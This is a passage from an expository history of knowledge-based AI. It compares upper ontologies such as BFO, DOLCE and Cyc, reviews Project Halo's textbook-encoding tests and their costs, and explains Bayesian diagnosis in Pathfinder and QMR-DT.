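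These aims don't fully determine the answers, though. Many philosophers who want to describe reality have concluded that the statue and the clay really are two things. The teams also chose different basic categories. *Toward a systematic conflict resolution framework for ontologies* lists several differences, including DOLCE's category for stuff, such as clay, which BFO doesn't have, and BFO's category for functions, which DOLCE doesn't have. Each team's treatment of the wooden table relies on a category that the other system lacks.

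Another of the shared examples shows how such a choice limits what an engineer can record. Mr. Potter, who teaches class 2C, resigns at the start of the spring break, and Mrs. Bumblebee replaces him after it. In DOLCE, "teacher of 2C" is one role that continues to exist during the break, although nobody fills it. In BFO, a role belongs to the person who has it, so Mr. Potter's role ends when he resigns, a different one begins when Mrs. Bumblebee replaces him, and the school has no role to advertise during the break. Otte and colleagues acknowledge that BFO had no well-developed treatment of such positions, and suggest another BFO category that might represent them.

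SUMO's developers aimed instead to combine what others had already written. *Merged Ontology* (2001), an early version of the file, starts from an upper ontology by the computer scientist John Sowa. It adds material from a well-known AI textbook, a theory of holes and a set of axioms about time. It also takes the "relatively noncontroversial elements" of theories of parts and wholes by Barry Smith and Nicola Guarino, leading developers of BFO and DOLCE respectively. This was a sensible way to get a usable file quickly, but it left out the most disputed parts.

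Lenat aimed to build Cyc as fast as possible. He wanted his team to make formal choices for practical rather than aesthetic reasons, so a set of partial theories that covered the common cases was good enough.

### Standards that allow several answers

*Merged Ontology* was a preliminary merger of the material submitted to the Standard Upper Ontology working group of the IEEE, an engineering association. Cycorp took part in the group, and in 1997 had already released part of Cyc's upper ontology free for any use, including commercial use. But the group faded away around 2003 without agreeing on a standard.

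At the 2006 Ontology Summit in the United States, developers of several upper ontologies issued a joint statement. They promised to work on relating their systems to one another, a more modest goal than choosing one. Progress was slow. The developers of BFO and DOLCE had agreed in principle several times that aligning the two would be useful, but for years the real work never started.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard, ISO/IEC 21838, that avoids the choice. Its first part sets requirements for upper ontologies, and each later part describes one that meets them. BFO's part appeared in 2021 and DOLCE's in 2023. Two organisations can therefore follow the standard and still give different answers about the statue. The standard makes it easier to see what each system assumes, but someone still has to translate between them.

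BFO has since become the most successful of the four as a shared standard. Otte and colleagues counted over 350 projects that used it in 2021, and Bailey and colleagues later put the number of extensions at over 700. It has only 38 classes and no terms from particular fields such as medicine, so a new user has relatively little to learn. The University at Buffalo (2022) also reported that CUBRC, a research company, gave Smith technical and financial help through the long ISO process.

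CUBRC had also developed the Common Core Ontologies, eleven ontologies that extend BFO with more specific terms such as "agent" and "artifact". According to CUBRC's *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data*, US defence and intelligence officials set up a joint working group on ontologies in April 2023. Gambini (2024) reported that, on the group's recommendation, the defence and intelligence chief data officers adopted BFO and the Common Core Ontologies as "baseline standards" in early 2024. The adoption is strong evidence that large organisations want a common upper ontology, but much weaker evidence that BFO's answers are better than DOLCE's or that the agencies' databases now exchange information more easily.

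It also doesn't extend to all of America's allies. IES is used across the UK's Ministry of Defence and in parts of the Australian defence sector. American and British defence agencies have therefore adopted ontologies that differ on whether a soldier is wholly present at each moment.

### Trees with souls

Lenat came to think that mistakes at the top of an ontology hardly matter, because they only make the knowledge base longer. In Tokyo in 1986, he saw the ontology of a Japanese project called Electronic Dictionary Research. By his account, its highest division was between things with souls and things without, and large trees had souls but small trees did not. The project's system could still represent that both kinds of tree have roots and need water and sunlight, but it needed two rules for each fact where Cyc needed one. Lenat concluded that this was "no big deal."

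Duplicating 2,000 general assertions about trees would make a knowledge base of a million assertions only 0.2 percent longer. But a division at the top of the ontology could affect much more than trees. If it doubled the whole of Cyc, the extra assertions would take another 2,000 person-years at the project's average rate. The actual time would be shorter, because copying a rule is much quicker than working one out, but the copies would also need maintenance. An engineer who corrected the rule about large trees would have to remember to correct the one about small trees too.

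A sapling would also have to move from the things without souls to the things with them as it grew. If a program treats its highest categories as permanent, as BFO does with nearly all of its classes, the sapling and the grown tree would have to be two different things, and nobody could record that an oak is a hundred years old.

Keet and Khan (2022) give Lenat's view some support. In *Foundational Ontologies*, they argue that for someone building an ontology of a particular field, the choice of upper ontology probably doesn't matter much, as long as they use one and understand it. This is plausible for a single team. If a museum's engineers all treat a statue as clay with a function, they can answer most of the questions visitors ask.

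But a single team has less need of an upper ontology, whose main purpose is to let separate teams share what they know. For that purpose, the evidence is against Lenat. Bailey and colleagues report that mapping one ontology to another rarely shows that their terms are equivalent, and more often reveals a real difference in meaning. Their team included people who had worked on each of the two systems they compared, so these differences are unlikely to be misreadings.

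Adding more rules can't remove such a difference. Suppose the sculptor's clay and her statue had begun and ended at exactly the same moments. In IES they would be one thing, because they occupy the same region of space and time, but in DOLCE they would still be two, because the clay constitutes the statue and nothing can constitute itself. A knowledge base that included both sets of assertions unchanged would contain a contradiction.

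In 1995 Lenat also proposed Cyc as a universal schema for linking databases built by different people, and even as a standard ontology for the World Wide Web. Cyc could have kept the two accounts of the statue in separate microtheories, so that neither contradicted the other. But it couldn't have answered a question that needed facts from both until someone worked out how to translate between them.

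## Project Halo: the price of encoding a science textbook

A science textbook should be easier to encode than common sense. It already has a defined vocabulary and explicit laws, and an exam can test how much of the book a program has mastered. In 2002 Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, began paying researchers to try it. The long-term aim of its Project Halo was a "Digital Aristotle", a program with enough scientific knowledge to tutor students and assist researchers.

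### Seventy pages of chemistry

Three teams took part in the pilot, from Cycorp, the German company Ontoprise, and the research institute SRI International, which worked with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. Each team had four months to encode about 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Their programs then took an exam of 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement (AP) test, which American school students take to earn college credit.

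Vulcan chose chemistry partly because these pages required little reasoning about diagrams or uncertainty. The programs didn't have to read English, because the teams spent two weeks translating the exam into their own formal languages. A committee checked that no translation contained more information than the English.

Three chemistry professors graded the exam independently. It had 168 parts, each worth one point for the answer and another for the explanation. The table shows roughly how each program did on the 50 multiple-choice questions and how long it took on the whole exam. After the exam, the teams improved their programs and ran them again.

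| Team | Multiple-choice answers correct | Time for the exam | Time after improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | About 70% | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Ontoprise | About 70% | 2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Cycorp | Just over 50% | Over 12 hours | 27 hours |

The later questions were harder. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) puts the teams' scores on the whole exam between 30 and 50 percent, with SRI first and Cycorp last. According to UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, SRI's answers were good enough for an AP score of 3 out of 5, which earns credit at some leading universities. The average student scored 2.82. But SRI had encoded only a small part of the AP syllabus, so the comparison assumes that its program would have done equally well on the rest.

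This was one of the few public tests of Cyc, and the result was disappointing. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the extra knowledge brought no measurable advantage. SRI did best even in the part of the exam where some questions needed a little common sense. However, Cycorp lost some marks only because its program sometimes gave more than one letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question. Its engineers may also have failed to use relevant knowledge that Cyc already had.

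In *Knowledge Representation in Practice*, a talk he gave as a manager at Vulcan, Greaves said he wanted knowledge-based systems to improve as they grew, as a search engine does when it indexes more pages. He thought existing systems got worse as they grew.

### Sixteen pages for one answer

All three programs could trace the rules behind an answer, but the teams turned these traces into English in different ways. SRI's engineers wrote a sentence or two for the program to print when it began to use a law and when it finished. Ontoprise's program ran a second round of inference over a log of the first, using 138 rules just for explanation in addition to the 345 it used to find answers. Cycorp's program generated its English automatically from the proof.

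The graders all preferred SRI's explanations. Some of Cycorp's ran to more than 16 pages, and a chemist had trouble finding the important chemistry among the routine arithmetic. MYCIN's builders had also found that printing the rules explained rather little, though their problem was missing reasons rather than too many. The best explanations in the pilot were readable because an engineer had written text for each law, which added to the cost of encoding it.

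### An acid that comes out alkaline

One exam question that defeated all three programs was about phenol, a very weak acid. It asked for the pH of an extremely dilute solution, whether the value was acceptable, and what might explain it if not. The usual shortcut for a weak acid estimates the concentration of hydrogen ions from the acid's strength, *K*ₐ, and its concentration, *C*:

$$[\text{H}^+] \approx \sqrt{K_a C} = \sqrt{(1.3 \times 10^{-10}) \times 10^{-5}} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-8}$$

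This gives an alkaline pH of about 7.4, which must be wrong because adding an acid to pure water can't make it alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water releases by itself. That is normally harmless, because the acid releases far more. Here the water alone would supply a concentration of 10⁻⁷, nearly three times the estimate for the phenol. Including both sources gives a pH just under 7.

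The shortcut works for most textbook exercises, but to answer the question, a program had to notice that its own result was absurd and work out which assumption had failed. The UT-Austin team called the systems' inability to reflect on their own reasoning one of their most intriguing shortcomings.

Another question was how the 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of it. The first means each molecule has three oxygen atoms, and the second means there are three molecules. All three programs contained the necessary knowledge, but none had a method for comparing the two meanings.

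The teams and Vulcan tried to find the cause of every lost mark. Friedland, Allen and colleagues (2004) presented the classification of failures they had developed for this in *Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems*, and acknowledged that its categories needed to be finer and more precise. Greaves attributed most of the failures to modelling errors by contractors who didn't know enough chemistry. A modelling error meant that an engineer had encoded a law incorrectly, overlooked an assumption or chosen the wrong level of detail.

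Ontoprise's experience suggests why engineers could have the textbook in front of them and still lack the knowledge in it. Its engineers first encoded the text without looking at Vulcan's 50 sample questions, and their knowledge base covered only about 30 percent of the questions. They raised coverage to about 70 percent by revising the knowledge base against the questions. SRI had started from the questions and worked back to the laws needed to answer them. It also employed four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into 35 pages of terms and laws before the engineers encoded anything. The other two teams later said they would use chemists if they did it again.

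### Ten million dollars for a textbook

Vulcan estimated that the pilot cost each team about $10,000 per page, and Greaves gave the same figure as an order of magnitude. At that rate, the pilot's 70 pages cost each team about $700,000, and a 1,000-page textbook would cost about $10 million. At a hypothetical salary of $100,000 a year, $10,000 would pay an engineer for just over five weeks.

The cost per page might fall over a whole book, because later chapters reuse earlier laws, or it might rise, because Vulcan had chosen fairly self-contained pages that avoided some of the hardest problems. The best program the project funded earned only about half the marks for its answers.

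SRI's knowledge base had about 150 laws and 65 terms. If SRI spent $700,000, each law or term cost about $3,300 on average, while Cyc's assertions cost just under $7 each. Encoding a law of chemistry takes much more work than writing most Cyc assertions, because someone has to write the calculation, the explanation and the tests.

### Letting scientists enter the knowledge

In 2004, Vulcan began a second phase in which scientists would enter the knowledge themselves. It chose AURA, a system that SRI, Boeing and the University of Texas built and that Gunning and colleagues describe in detail. AURA came with a 20-hour training course for scientists with at least a graduate degree in their subject.

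A biologist starts with the textbook on the screen and underlines the important words in a passage. AURA suggests matching concepts, and she connects them in a diagram, for example by drawing a "has part" link from "cell" to "ribosome". AURA then translates the diagram into logic. If she marks a nucleus as enough to make a cell eukaryotic, the result is in effect:

$$\forall c\,\bigl(\text{eukaryoticCell}(c) \leftrightarrow \text{cell}(c) \land \exists n\,(\text{nucleus}(n) \land \text{hasPart}(c,n))\bigr)$$

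In words, a cell is eukaryotic if and only if it has a nucleus. The biologist never has to see the formula.

AURA also filled in details that the scientists left out. Suppose a chemist draws two water molecules in one diagram, each with a hydrogen ion, and then marks the molecules as the same. AURA assumes that the hydrogen ions are also the same, although this doesn't follow from anything she has entered. Gunning and colleagues reported that such guesses were rarely wrong, and that scientists found the system much easier to use because of them.

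AURA let scientists write assertions, but knowledge engineers still controlled much of the ontology. The engineers had written a library of general concepts, such as "move", "attach" and "physical object", and the fixed list of relations that could link concepts. A scientist who needed a new relation had to ask an engineer to add it.

Different people, after four hours of training, rewrote the exam questions in simplified English. One question was how far a car travels if it accelerates from 12 to 25 metres per second in 6 seconds. The user typed five short sentences, beginning with "A car is driving." AURA calculated an acceleration of about 2.2 metres per second squared and a distance of 111 metres, and displayed the equations it had used.

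Other questions lost part of their meaning when users rephrased them for AURA. One described a cell with a wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole, and asked whether it was probably a eukaryotic, plant, prokaryotic or bacterial cell. AURA couldn't take multiple-choice questions, so the user had to split it into four yes-or-no questions. The rule about nuclei gives "yes" for eukaryotic, which is true, but the best answer is "plant" because it is more specific. The user also had to leave out "probably", because AURA's logic couldn't represent it.

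### Scores on new questions

BBN Technologies, an outside contractor, ran the evaluation. The scores below are for knowledge bases written by three scientists, one in each subject, who had worked closely with AURA's developers for months. They could test their work on one set of questions as they wrote, but didn't see the new questions until they had finished.

| Subject | Pages encoded | Score on questions known in advance | Score on all new questions |
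|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 76% | 47% |
| Chemistry | 67 | 73% | 18% |
| Physics | 78 | 79% | 36% |

(These are the figures in Gunning and colleagues' chart. Their text gives more than 40 percent for new questions in physics.)

Every score fell sharply on new questions. The drop was largest in chemistry, where the scientist had fitted the knowledge base too closely to the known questions and left gaps elsewhere in the syllabus. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting. Hand-written rules can evidently overfit too, and reading them one at a time wouldn't reveal it.

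Even these scores may overstate AURA's ability. Some questioners simplified the questions so much that AURA could answer correctly without doing all the reasoning the exam required. In the tests with newly trained questioners, the questioners also knew the correct answers, so they could tell when a rewording had worked.

Scientists new to AURA mainly needed time. On a set of biology questions chosen to suit the system, one newcomer's knowledge base scored 21 percent after 120 hours and 60 percent after 300. An experienced biologist limited to 120 hours also reached 60 percent.

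In a later experiment, three biologists in India worked as a team on the same 44 pages. They scored 75 percent on all the new questions, compared with 47 percent for SRI's own expert. Gunning and colleagues concluded, with some reservations, that the team had done better. A further reservation is that SRI had already seen these questions in the first evaluation and its staff gave the team's trainers constant support at first, so the questions may have influenced the advice even if nobody passed them on.

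Encoding cost less per page than in the pilot. SRI's biologist spent about 600 hours on 44 pages, or about 14 hours a page. At the same assumed salary and 2,000 working hours a year, that is about $700 a page, compared with $10,000 in the pilot. At 14 hours a page, one person would take about seven years to encode a 1,000-page textbook. These figures exclude the years spent building AURA and its library, and the resulting knowledge base fails on more than half of new questions.

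### What the scientists could not express

None of the individual scientists' knowledge bases scored above 80 percent, even on questions known in advance. Some of the remaining difficulty was in the logic and some was in the tools. Gunning and colleagues named these gaps:

- **Processes.** A biologist could list the stages of cell division in order, but AURA couldn't simulate them, and its simple descriptions of events would not be enough for more advanced material.
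- **Procedures.** Balancing a chemical equation is a series of steps, which is awkward to write as a set of true statements.
- **Diagrams.** Textbooks often show how things are arranged without describing it, so the scientists had to put this information into words or links themselves.
- **Qualitative reasoning.** AURA could solve an equation for an exact value, but had no general way to work out that one quantity rises as another falls.
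- **Common sense.** The person asking a question had to supply it, which was especially difficult in physics.

Uncertainty and analogy also caused trouble, although the project had concentrated on well-established science partly to avoid them. The gap in common sense is the most awkward problem for the original idea, because Vulcan had chosen a subject whose knowledge was already written down, yet the questions still depended on things nobody had thought worth printing. Cyc's developers had found the same with encyclopedia articles.

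### From Inquire to Aristo

SRI later encoded much more of the biology textbook and built Inquire, an electronic edition that could answer students' questions, such as what a structure consists of or how it differs from another. In a first controlled trial, community college students who used Inquire did better than those who used the printed book and those who used an ordinary electronic edition.

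The second comparison is more useful because it suggests that the students gained from the answers and not just from reading on a screen. However, this was a small, short trial reported by Inquire's own developers. It doesn't show whether the benefit would last through a whole course or justify encoding another textbook.

Allen's next attempt, Aristo, aimed to pass school science exams by combining programs that searched text with others that reasoned over stored facts. Peter Clark, who had worked on both the pilot and AURA while at Boeing, led the project at the Allen Institute for AI, which Allen founded in 2014. In 2019, the institute announced that Aristo had answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York State's eighth-grade science exam. Most of the recent improvement came from language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text and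 then on exam questions, without anyone writing out the theory behind the answers.

An eighth-grade exam is much easier than an AP exam, so Aristo's score isn't directly comparable with those of the Halo systems. But Aristo took its questions in ordinary English, and nobody had to rewrite them first. By 2026, the leading language models did so well on school science exams that the scores were of little use for comparing them.

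When the project changed methods, it gave up explanations drawn from the reasoning itself. If AURA had given the wrong distance for the car, a physicist could have found the bad equation among those displayed and corrected it for every later question. Aristo's language models scored each possible answer and chose the one with the highest score, so there was no equation to correct when they chose wrongly. Newer models can write out a solution that is much easier to follow than anything AURA printed, but that text isn't a reliable record of the network's calculation.

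## Pathfinder and QMR-DT: medical knowledge as probabilities

Doctors have to reason with uncertainty, which Project Halo's users could leave out of their questions. Pathfinder and QMR-DT, two medical systems of the 1980s and 1990s, stored experts' knowledge as probabilities and used Bayes' rule to draw conclusions. This makes them the closest precursors of the scientist AI's world model.

Shortliffe thought the doubts about probability that led to MYCIN's certainty factors would persist until somebody built a large probabilistic system and showed that it worked.

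### A burglar alarm and an earthquake

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node in a graph, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

In a standard example due to Jin Kim and Judea Pearl, a neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes remembers that an earthquake once set it off. The network has three nodes, with arrows from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm". On any given day, the probability of a burglary is 0.01 and the probability of an earthquake is 0.02 (all the numbers are invented). The fourth column below gives the probability that the alarm rings for each combination of burglary and earthquake.

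| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability before the alarm | Probability that the alarm rings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.0002 | 0.93 | 0.00019 |
| Yes | No | 0.0098 | 0.90 | 0.00882 |
| No | Yes | 0.0198 | 0.30 | 0.00594 |
| No | No | 0.9702 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |

The products add up to 0.01592, which is the overall probability that the alarm rings. The two rows with a burglary contribute 0.00901 of this. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 0.00901 / 0.01592, or about 0.57.

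On the way home, Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. Only the first and third rows are still possible, so the probability of a burglary falls to 0.00019 / 0.00613, or about 0.03. Earthquakes have no effect on burglaries, so the network has no arrow between them. But once the alarm has rung, evidence for one explanation makes the other less likely.

This network needs six numbers, only one fewer than the seven needed to describe all eight combinations directly. The difference grows with the network. If we add the neighbour's call, which depends only on the alarm, and the radio report, which depends only on the earthquake, the network needs 10 numbers instead of 31.

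### Why a rule can't have a fixed weight

An engineer using MYCIN's method would write "if the alarm rings, there is evidence of a burglary" and attach a certainty factor, but no single number is right. If Holmes doesn't know whether there has been an earthquake, the alarm is about 129 times as likely to ring with a burglary as without one. If he knows there has been an earthquake, it is only about 3 times as likely. A conversion that fits MYCIN's way of combining evidence turns these ratios into certainty factors of 0.99 and 0.68.

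In 1986, Heckerman and Horvitz argued in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* that this problem affects nearly all uncertain rules. They distinguished two kinds of modularity. Rules are syntactically modular if an engineer can add or delete one without rewriting the others, and semantically modular if the others also remain correct after the change. Builders of expert systems had assumed that syntactic modularity implied semantic modularity.

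A rule without exceptions, such as "If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect", stays true whatever else someone adds to the knowledge base. The program's behaviour can still change, as in the example of XCON's new power adaptor. An uncertain rule is different because its weight measures a change in belief, and that change depends on what the program already knows.

Their clearest example uses three urns. One contains equal numbers of black and white balls, one only white balls, and one only black. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. If the first ball is black, the probability that this is the mixed urn stays at one third. If the first ball is white and the second is black, it must be the mixed urn. So the rule "if the ball is black, it came from the mixed urn" should have a certainty factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

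Heckerman and Horvitz showed that a certainty factor can stay fixed only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This is almost never possible with more than two competing hypotheses, because a hypothesis can then be false in several ways. For example, "it is not the mixed urn" covers two urns that behave very differently. MYCIN had to choose among many organisms, and its builders had already admitted that many of their rules weren't modular in this sense. Horvitz and Heckerman's *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* reports the same hidden assumption in INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine.

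This undermines one of the main attractions of readable rules. A doctor can read a rule with a weight of 0.6 and approve of it, but she can't know whether 0.6 is right without knowing which other evidence the program will have when it uses the rule.

Bayesian networks are modular in a weaker way. Suppose Holmes realizes that it is April 1 and that he played a trick on his neighbour last year. An engineer adds a node for April Fools' Day and an arrow from it to the phone call. She must rewrite the table for the phone call, but the tables for the alarm, the burglary and the earthquake don't change. She also has to place the arrows correctly, and a missing arrow is easy to overlook.

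### Counting one clue twice

The earliest probabilistic programs for diagnosis, in the 1960s, mostly assumed that the patient had exactly one disease and that, given the disease, each finding was independent of the rest. Several were more accurate than experienced doctors on small problems. But one group of researchers found that accuracy fell as they added findings, and traced the fall to the independence assumption.

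A program that treats related findings as independent can count the same evidence twice. In certain diseases, lymph node tissue with abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) is much more likely to have damaged sinuses (the channels between the follicles). Suppose that diseases A and B are equally likely, and that each finding has a probability of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. A program that assumes independence multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4 for each finding, giving odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If the two findings always occur together, the second adds no evidence, and the odds should be 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80.

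With five such findings instead of two, the program would give A a probability of 0.999 when the evidence still justifies only 0.80, even though a pathologist could check every number in the program and find no errors.

### Fourteen thousand numbers from one expert

Pathfinder helped pathologists identify diseases from lymph node samples. Heckerman (1991) explains in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* that nonspecialists disagree with experts on as many as half of such cases, and that the mistakes can seriously harm patients. A patient whose Hodgkin's disease is mistaken for mononucleosis, a passing infection, goes without treatment for cancer, and a patient with the reverse misdiagnosis goes through cancer treatment needlessly.

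Heckerman, Horvitz and others at Stanford began Pathfinder in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. The first version used rules and had no way to handle uncertainty. For the second, they compared the simple probabilistic method that treats findings as independent with certainty factors and one other alternative to probability. The simple method was the most accurate.

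Its worst mistakes came from findings that Nathwani had given a probability of 0 when they were merely rare in a disease. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so a single zero rules out a disease however strongly the other findings support it. This caused wrong diagnoses in more than 10 percent of test cases. For Pathfinder III, he reassessed all the probabilities, taking more care with unlikely findings. He also worked through one feature at a time, comparing it across diseases, because he found this easier than working through one disease at a time.

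Pathfinder III still counted related clues twice. In 1986 Heckerman and Nathwani tried to draw a network with arrows between the features, but failed because Nathwani wasn't comfortable judging so many connections across 60 diseases at once. Heckerman therefore broke the job into smaller questions, using a method he called a similarity network. Nathwani first linked diseases that a pathologist might confuse. For each linked pair, he then drew a small network under the assumption that the patient had one of the two. Only four features, for instance, mattered for distinguishing two forms of Hodgkin's disease. A program then merged the small networks into one for all the diseases.

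A second method reduced the number of probabilities Nathwani had to give. He could often tell that a feature was equally common in two diseases without first working out how common it was. He sorted the diseases into groups for each feature and gave one set of probabilities per group. One abnormality of the follicles needed only five groups for all 63 diseases.

| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
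|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Features | 112 | 108 |
| Probabilities in the knowledge base | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours to define diseases and features | 8 | 8 |
| Hours to build the network | none | 35 |
| Hours to supply probabilities | 35–40 | 39 |

Pathfinder IV therefore took about 82 hours, and Nathwani supplied a probability roughly every ten seconds during the last 39. This is much faster than the 8 minutes of work behind an average assertion in Cyc, though a single probability is a much smaller piece of knowledge. The total excludes testing, and Heckerman credits Nathwani with four months of painstaking work building and evaluating the model.

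The mathematical guarantee that the small networks would merge correctly didn't cover probabilities of zero, which Pathfinder IV still contained, so Nathwani had to spend over eight hours checking the merged network by eye. He called it "quite painful". Raising a probability from zero later was also risky, because combinations that had been impossible became possible, and each needed numbers that nobody had supplied. He and Heckerman made several mistakes of this kind even though they were watching for them.

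When Nathwani estimated a probability twice, his answers rarely agreed to more than one significant figure. His probabilities were no more precise than the made-up digits Lenat had complained about in Cyc. They had to be tested on real cases to see whether they were good enough.

### Fifty-three cases

Heckerman compared the two versions of Pathfinder on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani looked at each sample and entered what she saw into both versions. Nathwani then read her list of features and rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10, without knowing which version had produced them.

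Pathfinder IV averaged 8.94 and Pathfinder III averaged 7.99, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Heckerman examined the 12 cases in which the new version did much better and found that double counting was directly responsible in only three. In five others, the network had helped because it used estimates that were easier for Nathwani to make. For certain large cells in a disease, he could first estimate which type would be present and then the colour for each type, instead of estimating the colour directly by averaging over the types in his head.

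Heckerman also measured the harm from wrong diagnoses, because a one-point difference on a ten-point scale doesn't show whether the extra work was worthwhile. His unit was the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Pathfinder III's best diagnosis matched the best one under Nathwani's own probabilities in 47 cases, and Pathfinder IV's matched in 50. The average harm per case fell from 340 micromorts with Pathfinder III to 16 with Pathfinder IV. Nathwani said he would pay about $20 to avoid one micromort, so Heckerman valued the improvement at roughly $6,000 a case. By that measure, three cases were enough to recover the cost of the 40 extra hours of work.

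This estimate is uncertain. All of Pathfinder III's harm came from six cases and all of Pathfinder IV's from three, and in the statistical test, a difference this large had an 8 percent probability of arising by chance.

More importantly, Nathwani's opinion of the listed features was the standard for a correct answer, and he also supplied the knowledge in both programs. The test therefore shows that Pathfinder IV reproduced his judgment more faithfully than the other program did. Heckerman had a good reason for not using the patients' actual diseases as the standard. In a separate study, he found that nonspecialists misread or missed so many features that their errors completely hid the difference between the two programs. That result may matter more to a hospital, because better probabilities are of little use if the person at the microscope enters the wrong features.

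### Six hundred diseases at once

Pathfinder could assume one disease at a time because two diseases rarely occupy the same part of a lymph node, but patients in a general hospital ward often have four or five diseases. INTERNIST-1 and its successor QMR (Quick Medical Reference) diagnosed such patients using a large hand-built knowledge base and informal scoring rules. A Stanford group translated that knowledge base into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT (DT for "decision-theoretic").

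The network has a top layer of about 600 diseases, each either present or absent, and a bottom layer of about 4,000 findings. Arrows run from each disease to the findings it can cause. If a finding has ten possible causes, its probability table needs an entry for each of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of those diseases. No doctor could supply these probabilities, and most of the combinations would never have occurred in a patient.

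QMR-DT's designers replaced the table with a formula called the noisy-OR. It assumes that each disease has its own separate chance of producing the finding, so the finding is absent only if every disease present fails to produce it:

$$P(\text{finding absent}) = (1 - q_0)\prod_{i\ \text{present}} (1 - q_i)$$

Here *q*ᵢ is the probability that disease *i* would produce the finding by itself. The "leak", *q*₀, is the probability that something outside the network produces it.

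Suppose the leak is 0.01 and the patient has two diseases, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5. The finding is absent with probability 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.099, so it appears with probability 0.901. A finding with ten causes now needs 11 numbers, one for each disease and one for the leak.

The assumption is often reasonable. Heckerman's example is peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen. A ruptured ectopic pregnancy can cause it by letting blood into the abdomen, and appendicitis can by leaking inflammatory substances. Neither process has much effect on the other. But under the noisy-OR, an extra disease can only make a finding more likely, so the formula can't represent a disease that prevents a fever by weakening the immune system.

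QMR-DT's other assumptions were cruder. It treated diseases as independent, although some diseases cause others. It also treated findings as independent given the diseases, so it could count related findings twice, a fault Heckerman had worked hard to remove from Pathfinder. And it did not represent degrees of severity. In *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989), Heckerman acknowledged these limitations and outlined ways to relax the assumptions, but his fast method of calculation depended on some of them.

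### Why each symptom doubles the work

Six hundred diseases have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, so a program can't go through them all. Heckerman's Quickscore method avoids the need to by handling negative and positive findings differently.

Negative findings are easy. The probability that a finding is absent is a product with a separate factor for each disease, so the program can adjust the diseases one by one. The probability that a finding is present is 1 minus such a product, which is no longer a product itself. For two positive findings and a particular combination of diseases, let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that each would have been absent. The probability that both are present is:

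$$(1-a)(1-b) = 1 - a - b + ab$$

Each of the four terms on the right is again a product, so the program can compute it quickly. But each additional positive finding doubles the number of terms. Ten findings give 1,024 terms, 20 give 1,048,576, and 36 give about 69 billion.

Quickscore took longer on cases with more positive findings. On a Macintosh II, it typically took less than a minute for nine positive findings, but it finished within 15 minutes on only a quarter of the 400 cases in the QMR team's library. Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, later used 48 difficult cases from teaching conferences, with a median of 36 positive findings and a maximum of 61. They estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the late 1990s.

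A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more findings in the same time. For networks in general, no known exact method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, so researchers looked for approximations.

One approach is to search for the few combinations of diseases that best explain the findings. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* points out that combinations of more than five or six diseases are usually too improbable to matter. The search worked on cases with few diseases, but Quickscore could already handle those.

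Another method is sampling. The program generates random combinations of diseases and gives more weight to those that explain the findings well. With enough samples, the estimates approach the true probabilities, but it is hard to know how many are enough. Jaakkola and Jordan ran a sampler twice on each of the 48 cases, with 400,000 samples each time. In many cases, the two runs gave very different probabilities for the same disease.

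Their variational method replaces the awkward formula for a positive finding with a simpler one that never gives a value below the true probability and splits into separate factors, one per disease. The program adjusts the replacements to match the originals as closely as possible, and keeps the exact formula for the findings where replacing it would cause the most error.

Four of the 48 cases had few enough positive findings for Quickscore to handle, and it took 27 seconds on average. The variational method, with 8 findings treated exactly, took about a tenth of a second. A doctor would have had to read the top 23 diseases on its list to be sure of seeing the 20 most probable. Jaakkola and Jordan also tested 24 cases for which the long sampling runs seemed trustworthy. In those cases, the doctor would have had to read the top 30 diseases on the variational method's list, or the top 70 on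 the list from a sampler that had run about 30 times as long.

The method can also calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits for each disease's probability. Across all 48 cases, the limits were close together for about a third of the diseases and too far apart to be informative for nearly half. Jaakkola and Jordan attributed the wide gaps mainly to rounding errors in Quickscore, which their program used for the findings it treated exactly.

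Exact methods also improved. *Exploiting Evidence in Probabilistic Inference* describes one that computed the probabilities of all 600 diseases at once instead of one at a time. The method was sometimes fast even with many positive findings.

Jaakkola and Jordan compared each approximation with the network's exact probabilities, or with their best estimate of them. Even a perfect approximation would have reproduced every mistake in the network, so none of these results measures how often QMR-DT diagnosed patients correctly. In 1989, Heckerman thought QMR-DT might significantly outperform the original QMR, and evaluations were under way. A related study, *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, compared the diagnostic accuracy of the noisy-OR with that of two simpler models in internal medicine.

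### Why doctors did not adopt them

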